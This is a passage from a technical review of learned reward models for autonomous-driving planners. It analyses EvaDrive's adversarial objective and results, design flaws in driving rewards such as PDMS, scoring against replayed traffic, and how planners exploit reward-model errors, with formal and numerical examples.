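Vᵢ(φ, θ) = E_planner[rᵢ(s, a)] − E_expert[rᵢ(s, a)]

where θ stands for the planner's parameters and φ for the reward model's. The first term is the average predicted score of the planner's trajectories, and the second is the average for the human drivers' trajectories. Training then solves

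min over φ, max over θ of Σ wᵢ Vᵢ(φ, θ)

with weights wᵢ that add up to 1. Suppose the safety score averages 0.90 for the planner and 0.95 for the experts, so V is −0.05. The planner's updates try to raise the 0.90, while the reward model's updates try to lower it and raise the 0.95.

One possible benefit is that the reward model keeps training on the planner's latest output. If the planner starts producing trajectories that the model overrates, the next update lowers their scores. But this loss also lowers the scores of good generated trajectories. It has no minimum either, because the reward model could keep lowering V by widening the gap between its scores for expert and generated driving. A supervised loss therefore pulls the predictions back towards the simulator's subscores. As a result, each score is a compromise between estimating the subscore and measuring how expert-like the trajectory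 is.

The planner trains for five epochs (passes through the data) while the reward model stays fixed, and then the reward model trains for five while the planner stays fixed. Over 30 epochs, each trains three times. The planner's loss also includes an imitation term, a penalty for producing similar trajectories, and a KL penalty.

The appendix gives the reward model's adversarial loss with the opposite signs:

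loss = E_planner[−Σ wᵢ rᵢ] + E_expert[Σ wᵢ rᵢ] + β · KL

Training the reward model by minimising the first two terms of the appendix formula as written would raise the scores of generated trajectories and lower those of expert ones. The planner would then earn more reward for whatever it already did. This is probably a misprint, since the accompanying text describes the direction correctly.

### The weights in EvaDrive

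Jiao and colleagues call EvaDrive "scalarization-free", but its adversarial objective is a weighted sum, and they describe it as "weighted scalarization" themselves. Their formula for updating the planner is

∇V = Σ wᵢ · E[rᵢ(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

Moving the sum inside the average gives E[(Σ wᵢ rᵢ(s, a)) · ∇ log π(a | s)], the ordinary policy gradient with a weighted sum as its reward, so it makes no difference here that the model predicted the scores separately. The separate scores do matter for the Pareto front, but Jiao and colleagues don't specify how they pick the final trajectory from the last round.

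The first attempt learned the weights together with the planner. The weights moved in whichever direction made the loss easiest to reduce, and training ended in mode collapse, where a generator keeps producing similar outputs. The planner's loss makes this failure likely because it contains −Σ wᵢrᵢ, which, for fixed scores, is lowest when all the weight is on the highest score. Suppose comfort scores 0.99 and safety 0.60. With equal weights, the term is −0.795, and moving all the weight to comfort lowers it to −0.99 without changing the driving. The term doesn't specify how much safety should matter, so that information has to come from outside it.

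Jiao and colleagues then set the weights by hand and compared four versions with the learned one:

| Weights | Collisions | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 89.3 | 90.1 | 76.5 | 88.2 | 91.7 | 87.2 |
| Conservative | 99.1 | 98.8 | 87.2 | 97.1 | 100 | 93.5 |
| Balanced | 98.9 | 98.5 | 91.9 | 96.2 | 100 | 94.2 |
| Aggressive | 98.7 | 97.9 | 93.3 | 95.8 | 100 | 94.9 |
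| Comfort-focused | 99.0 | 98.2 | 89.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 94.0 |

They explain the failure as a shift towards easy objectives such as comfort and progress at the expense of safety. But comfort and progress were also much worse with learned weights than with any of the manual settings, so mode collapse seems to have damaged the driving as a whole, not just the objectives that lost weight.

The PDMS of 87.2 for the learned weights can't be correct if the subscores are correct. The weighted part of the formula averages (5 × 76.5 + 5 × 88.2 + 2 × 91.7)/12 = 83.9, and multiplying by the collision and drivable-area scores can't raise it. The failure was therefore probably worse than it appears from the reported total.

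The manual weights change the driving style. Moving from the conservative to the aggressive version raises progress by 6.1 points and lowers every safety score. The aggressive version scores higher on PDMS, so the main results use it. Reproducing it would be difficult because the paper lists its weights in two different ways. The appendix text assigns the largest weight, 0.4, to progress, while the results table assigns it to "efficiency" and lists a separate "ego progress" objective with a weight of 0.2.

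### Results on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

On NAVSIM, the aggressive version of EvaDrive reached a PDMS of 94.9. DiffusionDrive, an earlier diffusion planner, scored 88.1 with the same type of image network. DriveSuprim scored 89.9 with that network and 93.5 with a much larger one, 1.4 points below EvaDrive.

Jiao and colleagues also built EvaDrive up one component at a time:

| Planner | PDMS | Gain |
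|---|---|---|
| Basic imitation | 83.1 | – |
| With the two-stage generator | 88.1 | 5.0 |
| With the multi-objective reward model | 91.7 | 3.6 |
| With several rounds | 93.7 | 2.0 |
| With Pareto guidance | 94.2 | 0.5 |
| With the adversarial step | 94.9 | 0.7 |

The two-stage generator, which does not involve rewards, made the largest difference. The reward model and the rounds account for almost all the rest. The gains from Pareto guidance and the adversarial step are so small that they could be partly due to chance. In *NAVSIM*, training the planner TransFuser with three random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.56. Jiao and colleagues report no repeated runs of EvaDrive, so its scores may vary more or less than that.

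Another of their comparisons is meant to show the value of keeping the objectives separate. A planner trained with PPO on a single weighted reward scored 91.7, while EvaDrive without the adversarial step and Pareto guidance scored 93.5 (the equivalent planner in the table above scored 93.7). But the planner with the multi-objective reward model and only one round also scored 91.7. Jiao and colleagues don't say how many rounds the single-reward planner used. If it used one, the extra rounds could explain the whole difference. TrajHF, which learns a single reward from human preferences, scored 94.0, higher than the 93.5 for EvaDrive without the two components.

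On Bench2Drive, EvaDrive had a driving score of 64.96, a success rate of 40.45 per cent (about 89 of the 220 routes) and a comfort score of 18.80. DriveTransformer, another planner in the comparison, had almost the same driving score (65.02) and slightly better comfort (20.78), but a lower success rate (35.01 per cent). Jiao and colleagues use "closed-loop" to describe the exchange between planner and reward model in EvaDrive's training, which doesn't give the planner practice in recovering from the car's own mistakes on the road.

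EvaDrive has the highest PDMS of the planners listed in the survey by Yang and colleagues. CRAFT, which also doesn't use a large pretrained language or vision-language model, reached a driving score of 75.79 and a success rate of 56.36 per cent on Bench2Drive. TakeVLA, which uses such a model and learns from human takeovers, reached 89.72 and 73.73 per cent. *NAVSIM* itself warns that a high PDMS doesn't guarantee good closed-loop driving.

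The comfort results differ most between benchmarks. EvaDrive passes every comfort check in PDMS but scores 55.9 on extended comfort in NAVSIM v2. DriveSuprim, which uses the same type of image network, scores 77.0, and human drivers score 90.1. EvaDrive therefore seems to change its plan abruptly from one frame to the next, which could also explain its low comfort score on Bench2Drive.

### Scoring higher than the human drivers

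EvaDrive's PDMS is 0.1 points above that of the human drivers in *NAVSIM*:

| Driver | Collisions | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 | 99.9 | 94.8 |
| EvaDrive | 98.9 | 98.5 | 93.9 | 96.2 | 100 | 94.9 |

EvaDrive and the human drivers have nearly the same total, but their subscores differ. EvaDrive scores 6.4 points higher on progress, which adds about 2.7 points to the weighted part of PDMS and makes up for its safety failures. Its drivable-area score of 98.5 means that the car left the road in about 180 of the roughly 12,000 test scenes. Its collision score corresponds to between 130 and 260 at-fault collisions, depending on how many were with static objects. The human drivers have almost none of these failures, though NAVSIM's selection of scenes favours the human drivers. On NAVSIM v2, EvaDrive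 scores 86.3 and the human drivers score 90.3.

The adversarial loss can't explain how the planner comes to make more progress than the human experts, because it trains the reward model to score the experts higher on every objective. Once the planner makes more progress than they do, this conflicts with the simulator's labels, which correctly give the planner the higher progress score. Only the supervised loss, which trains the reward model to match those labels, can still teach it to reward additional progress.

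The human drivers still score higher on collisions, drivable area and time to collision, so both losses favour expert driving there and the adversarial step could help. If this is how the step helps, its gain of 0.7 points should come mainly from these three scores. Jiao and colleagues report only the total PDMS for that step, so the gain could equally have come from progress.

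## Errors in the objective the model is taught

When the labels themselves rank the wrong behaviour higher, developers have to look for the error in the scoring rule. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) is the founding study of such errors in driving rewards.

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. For ten of these, they tried to reconstruct the full reward function, usually by writing to the researchers. The rewards were written by hand, but a model trained to predict such a reward inherits its faults. Knox and colleagues suggest applying their checks to learned rewards too, since there is no obvious way to evaluate a learned reward when nobody can write down the true objective.

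### Eight checks on a reward function

Failing any of the first four checks shows that the reward is faulty. Failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless | At least 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trajectories the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 rewards |
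| Risk tolerance | The reward allows more crashes than people would accept | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Trained policies behave badly in a way the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing objective | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | Not counted |
| Redundant objectives | Two terms measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Developers adjusted the reward until the policy behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
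| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 papers |

A typical shaping reward is for staying near the centre of the lane. Good drivers usually do this, but it isn't the goal of driving, and sometimes moving over is better. The mild loophole came from such a term, which led the trained cars in a racing game to keep to the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line.

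Adjusting a reward by trial and error is risky because developers fit it to the weaknesses of one training algorithm. A stronger algorithm, or the same one with more training, may find behaviour that the developers never saw while adjusting the reward.

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never sets off. Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison, and seven of those ranked the crash higher. The reward in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2019) shows how this happens. At 5 metres per second, the car earns about 5 points every tenth of a second, and a collision subtracts 10 points, so about 0.2 seconds of driving offsets a crash. Crashing halfway gives a total of about 600 points, compared with −50 for staying parked.

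### The crash rate a reward allows

The risk check finds the crash rate at which a reward ranks driving and staying parked equally. Let G be the total reward of a drive, and let p be the share of drives that succeed, with the others crashing halfway. Knox and colleagues solve

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

and convert the answer to a distance:

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

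The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful drives per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-route driven before the crash.

*Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained a planner to cross junctions. The planner receives a reward of −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a left turn covers 20 metres and takes 4 seconds, with a limit of 20 seconds.

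- A successful turn takes 20 steps and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- Waiting until the time runs out takes 100 steps and scores −1.
- Crashing halfway scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.

This gives p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835, or about five successful turns for each crash. Under this reward, any car that covers more than about 110 metres per crash scores higher by driving than by waiting.

The strictest of the nine rewards belongs to LeTS-Drive, a 2019 planner for driving among crowds, and it allows one crash per 1.02 km. (The paper prints a total of −515.71 for the crash, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and only that value leads to the 1.02 km.)

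For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported crash rates of American drivers. They estimated the rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by multiplying the sober rate for that age by 37, which gives roughly one crash per 2,000 km. Under LeTS-Drive's reward, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drivers would still be acceptable.

The comparison is rough, but the corrections it needs are small beside a gap of more than a thousandfold. Police don't record every minor collision, and 20 metres of junction are more dangerous than 20 metres of ordinary road. Knox and colleagues also leave out discounting. Applying the planner's discount factor of 0.99 at every step would change what the junction reward allows from a crash every 0.11 km to one every 0.14 km. One of the nine rewards was for the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

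Knox and colleagues argue that developers don't need a low collision penalty to keep a beginner policy from learning to stand still. They say training can start from a better policy, or the penalty can be raised gradually to its proper value. Planners that first learn by imitation already start from a better policy.

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues found many of the same faults. Many rewards still gave the same penalty for a minor bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine papers left out comfort, and at least four of those were from 2022 or 2023. The only method the review found for validating a reward was the manual one by Knox and colleagues. The review didn't repeat their counts, and it covers several of the same papers, so it can't show whether the faults have become rarer.

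PDMS passes the preference check because it ranks a parked car above one that hits another road user. But it does badly on risk tolerance because, as calculated earlier, it can favour a policy that crashes once in 12 scenes.

### A missing objective

Suppose the navigation command is to turn left, but the planner proposes driving safely straight on. Most of the distance covered in four seconds may lie before the turn, so the trajectory could still achieve 0.8 of the reference progress. If it passes every other check, its PDMS is 0.92. A correct left turn that slows for the bend and achieves 0.7 of the reference progress scores 0.88. A reward model that has learned PDMS perfectly would therefore score the wrong route higher, which is why DriveReward adds a command-following score.

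Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar gap with driving direction in *When the Score Becomes the Target*. The original NAVSIM program measures whether the car drives against traffic but gives this check zero weight in PDMS. The researchers shifted route-following trajectories sideways into the wrong lane without changing their speeds. In 42 pairs with otherwise nearly identical subscores, the shifted car drove an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, but PDMS differed by only 0.00002. A separate head for driving direction wouldn't help here, because its prediction would have zero weight in the combined score.

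Because PDMS doesn't score driving direction, training on it can make such driving more common. Reinforcement learning raised the PDMS of ReCogDrive, a planner with 2 billion parameters, from 0.863 to 0.905, while its direction score fell from 0.980 to 0.967. A version with 8 billion parameters changed in the same way. But another planner, NoRD, improved its direction score from 0.946 to 0.963 while training on PDMS. It started from a much lower PDMS and chooses from a fixed set of human-derived trajectories, which may have kept it from learning odd manoeuvres.

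The losses can be much larger. After reinforcement learning, extended comfort in the first stage of NAVSIM v2's two-stage test fell from 0.764 to 0.329 for the smaller ReCogDrive and from 0.769 to 0.204 for the larger one. PDMS doesn't measure extended comfort. Both planners stayed on the road more often and made more progress, but their total scores didn't change by more than chance could explain.

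### A threshold that hides severity

Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, and the car is too close to stop. In one trajectory the car brakes hard and hits the child at 3 metres per second, and in another it keeps its speed and hits the child at 12. PDMS gives both trajectories 0, so it does not reward a planner for braking once a collision is certain.

LeTS-Drive's reward handles this case better, although it allows far too many crashes overall. It subtracts 1000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision, where v is the speed of impact in metres per second, so the braking car loses 9,500 points and the other car loses 144,500.

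Thresholds also hide differences among trajectories that pass. In the NAVSIM evaluations by Zhu and colleagues, only 0.14 per cent of trajectories failed the comfort check. In 274 of 450 scenes, several trajectories proposed by the planner DiffusionDriveV2 tied for the highest PDMS, even though their headings swung back and forth by different amounts. In one case, a visibly weaving plan scored 0.979, while the human driver scored 0.878.

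Zhu and colleagues tried replacing the threshold with each of three continuous comfort scores, and DiffusionDriveV2 kept its advantage over the earlier DiffusionDrive under all of them. This may be because NAVSIM scores the car's simulated motion rather than the plan itself. The simulated controller that steers the car along the plan smooths out much of the weaving. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed the plans themselves, removing at least 70 per cent of the weaving, the average PDMS changed by less than 0.01.

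The score is arguably right to ignore weaving that the controller removes before the passengers feel it, but only as long as the car on the road has a similar controller.

### A weight that fits one context

The reward in *Deep Distributional Reinforcement Learning Based High-Level Driving Policy Determination* (2019) gives 0.5 points for overtaking another vehicle and subtracts 0.25 for each lane change. A car on a motorway that moves left, passes a lorry and moves back earns 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, but it earns 0.25 if it stays in the left lane after passing. The reward therefore favours staying left, which is illegal in some American states, where drivers must keep right except when passing. The lane-change penalty does little harm where drivers may stay in either lane.

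The lane-change penalty is also wrong when a pedestrian is walking unsteadily along the edge of the road, because changing lanes would give them more room. A fixed target speed causes a similar problem. Abouelazm and colleagues found that the target speeds in many rewards are based on the speed limit, without adjusting for heavy traffic or bad weather.

None of the papers in the review changed the reward to suit the context. The review discusses one option, a *reward machine*, which divides driving into situations such as merging or following a lane, gives each its own reward, and uses rules to switch between them. But someone has to write those rules, and a wrong switch would apply the wrong reward. EPDMS has a simple version of this switching, since it doesn't check lane keeping at intersections.

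Passengers also differ in what they need from a trip. Knox and colleagues give the example of two people going to a drugstore, one for urgently needed medicine and the other for a snack. A delay matters far more to the first, even though the scene and the trajectory are the same. Giving a reward model more camera images can't solve this if the formula that labelled its training data gave both trips the same label.

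Knox and colleagues propose expressing every objective in money, which would replace arbitrary weights with estimates of what people would pay. Such estimates already exist for the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Comfort and the passenger's time would also need estimates, which would still vary from trip to trip.

### Scoring against a recording

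Replayed traffic can make a label wrong in either direction. If the oncoming driver in a recording slowed to let the human turn left, the replayed car slows at the same moment whatever the planner does. A plan that hesitates for two seconds before turning may therefore pass the collision check, although a real driver who saw the hesitation might have driven on. A plan can also wrongly fail the check because the replayed car doesn't brake as a real driver would.

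There is little direct evidence of how much this harms planners. *When the Score Becomes the Target* includes one relevant comparison, for a planner called Plan-R1. Reinforcement learning raised Plan-R1's closed-loop score by 0.034 in replayed traffic and by 0.067 in reactive traffic, so the improvement didn't depend on other cars not reacting to the planner.

Scoring a single plan against a recording also leaves out how the car's own movement affects its next plan. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond the Benchmark* using SimWAM, a diffusion-based planner released by other researchers. They adapted it to 51 minutes of human driving in a city centre, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. One version used a "trajectory reward", which scores the whole predicted trajectory with an extended form of EPDMS that adds stop signs, pedestrian crossings and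 people directing traffic.

They then tested the planners in closed loop on 90 four-second events. A generative model produced new front-camera images as the car moved, and the planner replanned every 0.53 seconds. The released planner had failed in open loop on half of the events. The last five columns are percentages of events, and the results for reinforcement learning are averages over three training runs.

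| Training | Open-loop score | Success | Collisions | Off road | Rule violations | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released planner | 0.698 | 82.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, then trajectory reward | 0.809 | 78.1 | 12.2 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with generated images | 0.779 | 93.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
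| Imitation, then HA-RL | 0.785 | 95.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The trajectory reward produced the best open-loop score and the worst success rate. The open-loop score rose from 0.784 with imitation alone to 0.809, while the success rate fell from 84.4 to 78.1 per cent, a drop of about six of the 90 events. Most of the open-loop gain came from comfort, and progress fell slightly.

Zhu and colleagues traced the problem to the start of each plan, the only part the car drives before it plans again. Training with the trajectory reward left this first segment on average 0.70 metres per second faster than the car's current speed. Each new plan starts from the higher speed and can add the same amount again, so if nothing counteracted this, the car would gain about 5 metres per second over the four seconds. The trajectory reward hardly changes in response to such an error. When the researchers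 made the first segment of human trajectories 1 metre per second faster, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average.

The offset was already 0.64 after imitation, so this better explains why the trajectory reward didn't repair the planner than why the planner got worse. Another test, which applied the reward to the released planner without the imitation stage, is stronger evidence against the reward. Success fell from 82.2 to 62.6 per cent, and collisions rose from 4.4 to 24.8 per cent.

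### Scoring what the car does next

The alternative by Zhu and colleagues, Human-Anchored Reinforcement Learning (HA-RL), keeps the recorded camera images but updates the car's own position and speed according to its plans:

1. The planner proposes a group of eight plans for a recorded frame.
2. For each plan, the program drives the first segment and gives the planner the resulting speed and position together with the next recorded image. The planner plans again, and this repeats for a few seconds.
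3. The program scores the path the car actually drove, not the one it first predicted.
4. The update makes plans that score above the group's average more probable.

The reward is

R = R_exec × (α + (1 − α) · R_hum)

where R_exec is the score of the driven path and α is 0.5. R_hum is 1 if the speed change in the first segment is within 1 metre per second of the range seen in human driving under similar conditions, and it falls to 0 over the next metre per second. It is also 0 if the segment causes a collision or leaves the road. A plan with R_exec = 0.9 therefore gets 0.9 if its speed change is normal and 0.45 if it is far outside the human range.

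With HA-RL, success reached 95.2 per cent, and the speed offset almost disappeared, at −0.07 metres per second. Nearly all of the improvement came from scoring the driven path. Without the comparison with human speeds, success was 94.4 per cent, a difference of less than one event. One simulated drive took 0.9 seconds of computing with HA-RL, compared with 17 seconds when the generative model produced the images. Using recorded images works only while the car stays close to its recorded path, because otherwise the images no longer match its position.

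An event counts as a stall if the car stops after covering less than half the human's distance without a good reason, such as a stop line or a blocked road. The released planner stalled in 10 per cent of events. Imitation removed all of these stalls but nearly doubled the collisions. HA-RL kept both stalls and collisions low, but it needed the imitation stage first. Applied directly to the released planner, it cut collisions to 0.7 per cent but raised stalls to 14.1 per cent, so part of the drop in collisions came from the car stalling more often.

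When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 180 NAVSIM events, success rose with the trajectory reward instead of falling, from 88.3 to 89.6 per cent, and reached 90.9 per cent with HA-RL. In the closed-loop tests, other road users followed their recorded movements, so the experiment shows the harm of ignoring the car's own feedback but doesn't test the effect of ignoring other drivers' reactions.

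*When the Score Becomes the Target*, by an overlapping team, found that how a simulator moves the car can reverse the effect of training. When a simulated controller followed the plans, reinforcement learning raised the closed-loop PDMS of the smaller ReCogDrive by 0.218. When the simulator placed the car exactly on its planned positions, the same training lowered the score by 0.236. Qwen-Drive, another planner, showed a similar reversal. With exact placement, its plans usually predicted slowing down, but each new plan replaced that slowdown with a higher speed. NoRD improved under both conditions. A real car has a controller, so the first condition is closer to real driving, but a planner that depends on one controller may fail with another.

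### When caution causes harm

Stopping can sometimes be unsafe. In September 2026, several outlets reported on workplace injury records that TechCrunch had obtained from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025 among people testing cars for Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. One Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work.

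Other stops had no apparent cause. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that a driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after one of them. Zoox drivers described abrupt braking for debris that wasn't there. Some stops happened because the automated system shut down after an internal fault. *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) notes that passengers have experienced sudden stops too.

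Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test cars had driven. The reports don't include a per-mile injury rate that could be compared with that of human drivers. No public information traces any of these stops to a reward model. The reported explanations are perception errors and system shutdowns.

Still, a driving reward can easily miss injuries like these. Suppose a car brakes hard for debris that doesn't exist, achieves 0.3 of the reference progress and fails only the comfort check. Its PDMS is 0.54, against 0.71 for a gentle stop with the same progress. This difference is the same whether the braking slightly exceeds the comfort limit or injures the person inside.

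A higher penalty for hard braking would involve a trade-off. If the penalty is 100 points for a collision and 1 for a hard stop, braking hard scores better whenever it has more than a 1 per cent chance of preventing a collision. Raising the penalty for the stop to 5 points raises that threshold to 5 per cent. The car would then brake less often for imaginary debris, but would also not brake hard for a real child if it put the chance of a collision at 3 per cent.

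## How a planner exploits the model's mistakes

A reward model trained on sensible labels can still make mistakes, such as giving a good collision score to a path that runs into a low trailer. If the planner proposes such a path during training, the update makes the planner more likely to propose it again. Underrating a safe path does less harm, because the planner usually has other good options.

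### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

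A proxy reward is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is *unhackable*. It may give two policies the same return when one is better, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

Suppose PDMS is the true reward and two policies each drive through the same 100 scenes, five of which contain a low trailer. The first policy slows down for trailers and scores 0.90 in every scene. The second drives a little faster and scores 0.92 in 95 scenes, but it hits the trailer in the other five and scores 0. The reward model doesn't detect low trailers, so it gives the second policy 0.92 in all 100 scenes.

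| Policy | True average | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down for trailers | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Doesn't slow down | 0.874 | 0.920 |

Skalse and colleagues also showed that a proxy is almost never safe to optimise over the set of all possible policies, including ones that choose actions at random. It is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

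Suppose, for example, that the true and proxy rewards both give the best policy 1 and the worst policy 0, and that a third policy has a true return of 0.6 and a proxy return of 0.8. A fourth policy chooses at random before each drive, following the best policy with probability 0.7 and the worst otherwise. Its expected return is 0.7 under both rewards, so it ranks above the third policy under the true reward and below it under the proxy. The same construction works whenever the two rewards place a policy at different points between the worst and the best. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result even when only policies close to the highest proxy return are considered.

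Unhackable proxies do exist for a finite set of policies. The paper's example is a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. Roughly, a proxy can leave out details if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes.

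ZTRS picks from a fixed set of 16,384 trajectories, which makes about 134 million pairs in each scene. An unhackable reward model could not rank any of these pairs in the opposite order to the true reward. Few learned models could meet this standard, and a planner can find a good trajectory without it.

The definition is also strict because it counts reversals of any size, whether or not training would ever reach the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking, and they suggest counting a reversal only if the true returns differ by more than some tolerance. A tolerance of 0.05, though, would exclude the trailer example, because five crashes in 100 scenes lower the average by only 0.026.

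### How selection favours overrated trajectories

An unbiased reward model can still, on average, overrate the candidates a planner selects. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The candidate with the highest score is then the one with the largest positive error. On average, that error is 1.0 standard deviation with 4 candidates, 1.8 with 16 and 2.3 with 64. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the model overrates the highest-scoring of 64 candidates by 0.23 on average.

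Real candidates differ in quality, so a high score reflects both a good trajectory and a lucky error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for separating the two. If the true score X and the error Z are independent and normal, and Z averages zero, the expected true score of a candidate with predicted score p is

E[X | p] = m + (p − m) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

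where m is the average true score. The table applies this to the best of 64 candidates whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Standard deviation of the error | Predicted advantage over the average candidate | True advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

As the errors grow, the winner's predicted score rises and its true score falls. Even in the last row, though, the winner is better than the average candidate, and adding candidates would still help. Under these assumptions, choosing a higher predicted score never lowers the expected true score. As Gao and colleagues point out, this kind of error alone therefore can't explain cases where more optimisation makes the result worse.

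If the reward model's errors are larger for unusual trajectories, they can lead the planner to choose a worse one. Suppose 60 ordinary candidates are equally good and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.02. Four unusual candidates are worse by 0.1, but the training data contained few like them, so the errors on these have a standard deviation of 0.2. One of the four then gets the highest score about two times in three. A planner that searches widely will propose more of these unusual trajectories.

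Small differences in score can also decide which candidate the planner selects. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) exploit this in *Off the Rails* with attacks that make planners select unsafe candidates.

### Collisions that the model misses

Average scores matter less for safety than the chance of selecting a crash. Suppose 2 per cent of a planner's candidates are unsafe and the reward model gives a fifth of those a passing score. Each candidate then has a 0.4 per cent chance of being both unsafe and missed. The chance that at least one of N candidates is such a case is

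1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.2)ᴺ

This is 1.6 per cent with 4 candidates, 6.2 per cent with 16 and 23 per cent with 64. The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent, that the model's misses are independent, and that both rates are the same in every scene.

The car may not follow a missed unsafe candidate even when there is one. If the planner picked at random among the candidates with passing scores, it would pick a missed unsafe one about 0.4 per cent of the time, whatever the value of N. If a missed unsafe candidate had the highest score whenever one was present, the planner would pick one 23 per cent of the time with 64 candidates.

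Driving scores push the result towards the higher figure, since many trajectories are unsafe because they make more progress. In the left turn, a reward model that overlooks the oncoming car gives turning ahead of it full marks for both safety and progress. If the path is smooth, the turn's predicted PDMS is 1, compared with 0.63 for waiting. An unsafe trajectory that is slow, such as one that drifts into a parked car, doesn't have this advantage.

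The assumption that misses are independent is also unrealistic. If the model doesn't detect a dark car at dusk, it will probably miss every collision with that car. If the model misses all unsafe candidates in a fifth of scenes and none in the rest, the chance that a set of 64 contains a missed unsafe candidate falls to about 15 per cent. But in the scenes where the model fails, it flags none of the unsafe candidates.

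Selection can only exploit the reward model's mistakes on the candidates it is given, but reinforcement learning also changes which candidates the planner proposes. If each update raised the odds of proposing an unsafe trajectory that the reward model misses by 20 per cent, that trajectory's share of the proposals would grow from 0.4 per cent to about 13 per cent after 20 updates. The next batch would then contain more of these trajectories, all with high rewards.

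### Why separate heads don't remove the problem

Using several heads gives less protection when they make the same mistakes. Suppose the collision and time-to-collision heads each miss 20 per cent of the trajectories that crash. Both heads would miss only 4 per cent of those trajectories if their errors were independent, but 20 per cent if they missed the same ones. Heads that share a scene network are often closer to the second case.

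Even when one head detects the danger, the combination rule determines how much that lowers the total score. If the time-to-collision head gives a smooth, fast trajectory 0 but the collision head passes it, the predicted PDMS is still 0.58, only slightly below the 0.63 for waiting in the left turn. If the time-to-collision head gave it 0.2 instead, the predicted PDMS would rise to 0.67 and the fast trajectory would score higher than waiting.

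Optimisation also exploits the least accurate head the most. Suppose three heads have equal weights and independent normal errors, with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2. The third head accounts for 0.04 of the total error variance of 0.045, or 89 per cent. On average, it also contributes 89 per cent of the winner's overestimate, so two accurate heads provide little protection against a poor one. Yang and colleagues warn that a combined score may rise because an easy component improves, without better driving overall. EvaDrive's failed attempt to learn its weights involved a similar shortcut.

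Pareto selection has the same weakness, because a trajectory is always on the Pareto front if one head overestimates its score by enough. EvaDrive then uses the front to guide the next round of proposals.

The safety heads are also likely to make the most dangerous mistakes, because they learn from few crashes. Suppose a training set has 100,000 trajectories, 1 per cent of them crash, and 1 per cent of the crashes involve low trailers. The collision head then has only ten low-trailer crashes to learn from, and predicting no collision for all ten would lower its accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Training repeatedly on those ten examples may not help much. In language-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the final result substantially, but training four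 times on the same data made no difference.

Adding a head can still help when the reward model has none for an objective, as with extended comfort in IRL-VLA. This makes the reward more complete but doesn't correct mistaken predictions.

### The traffic-control experiments

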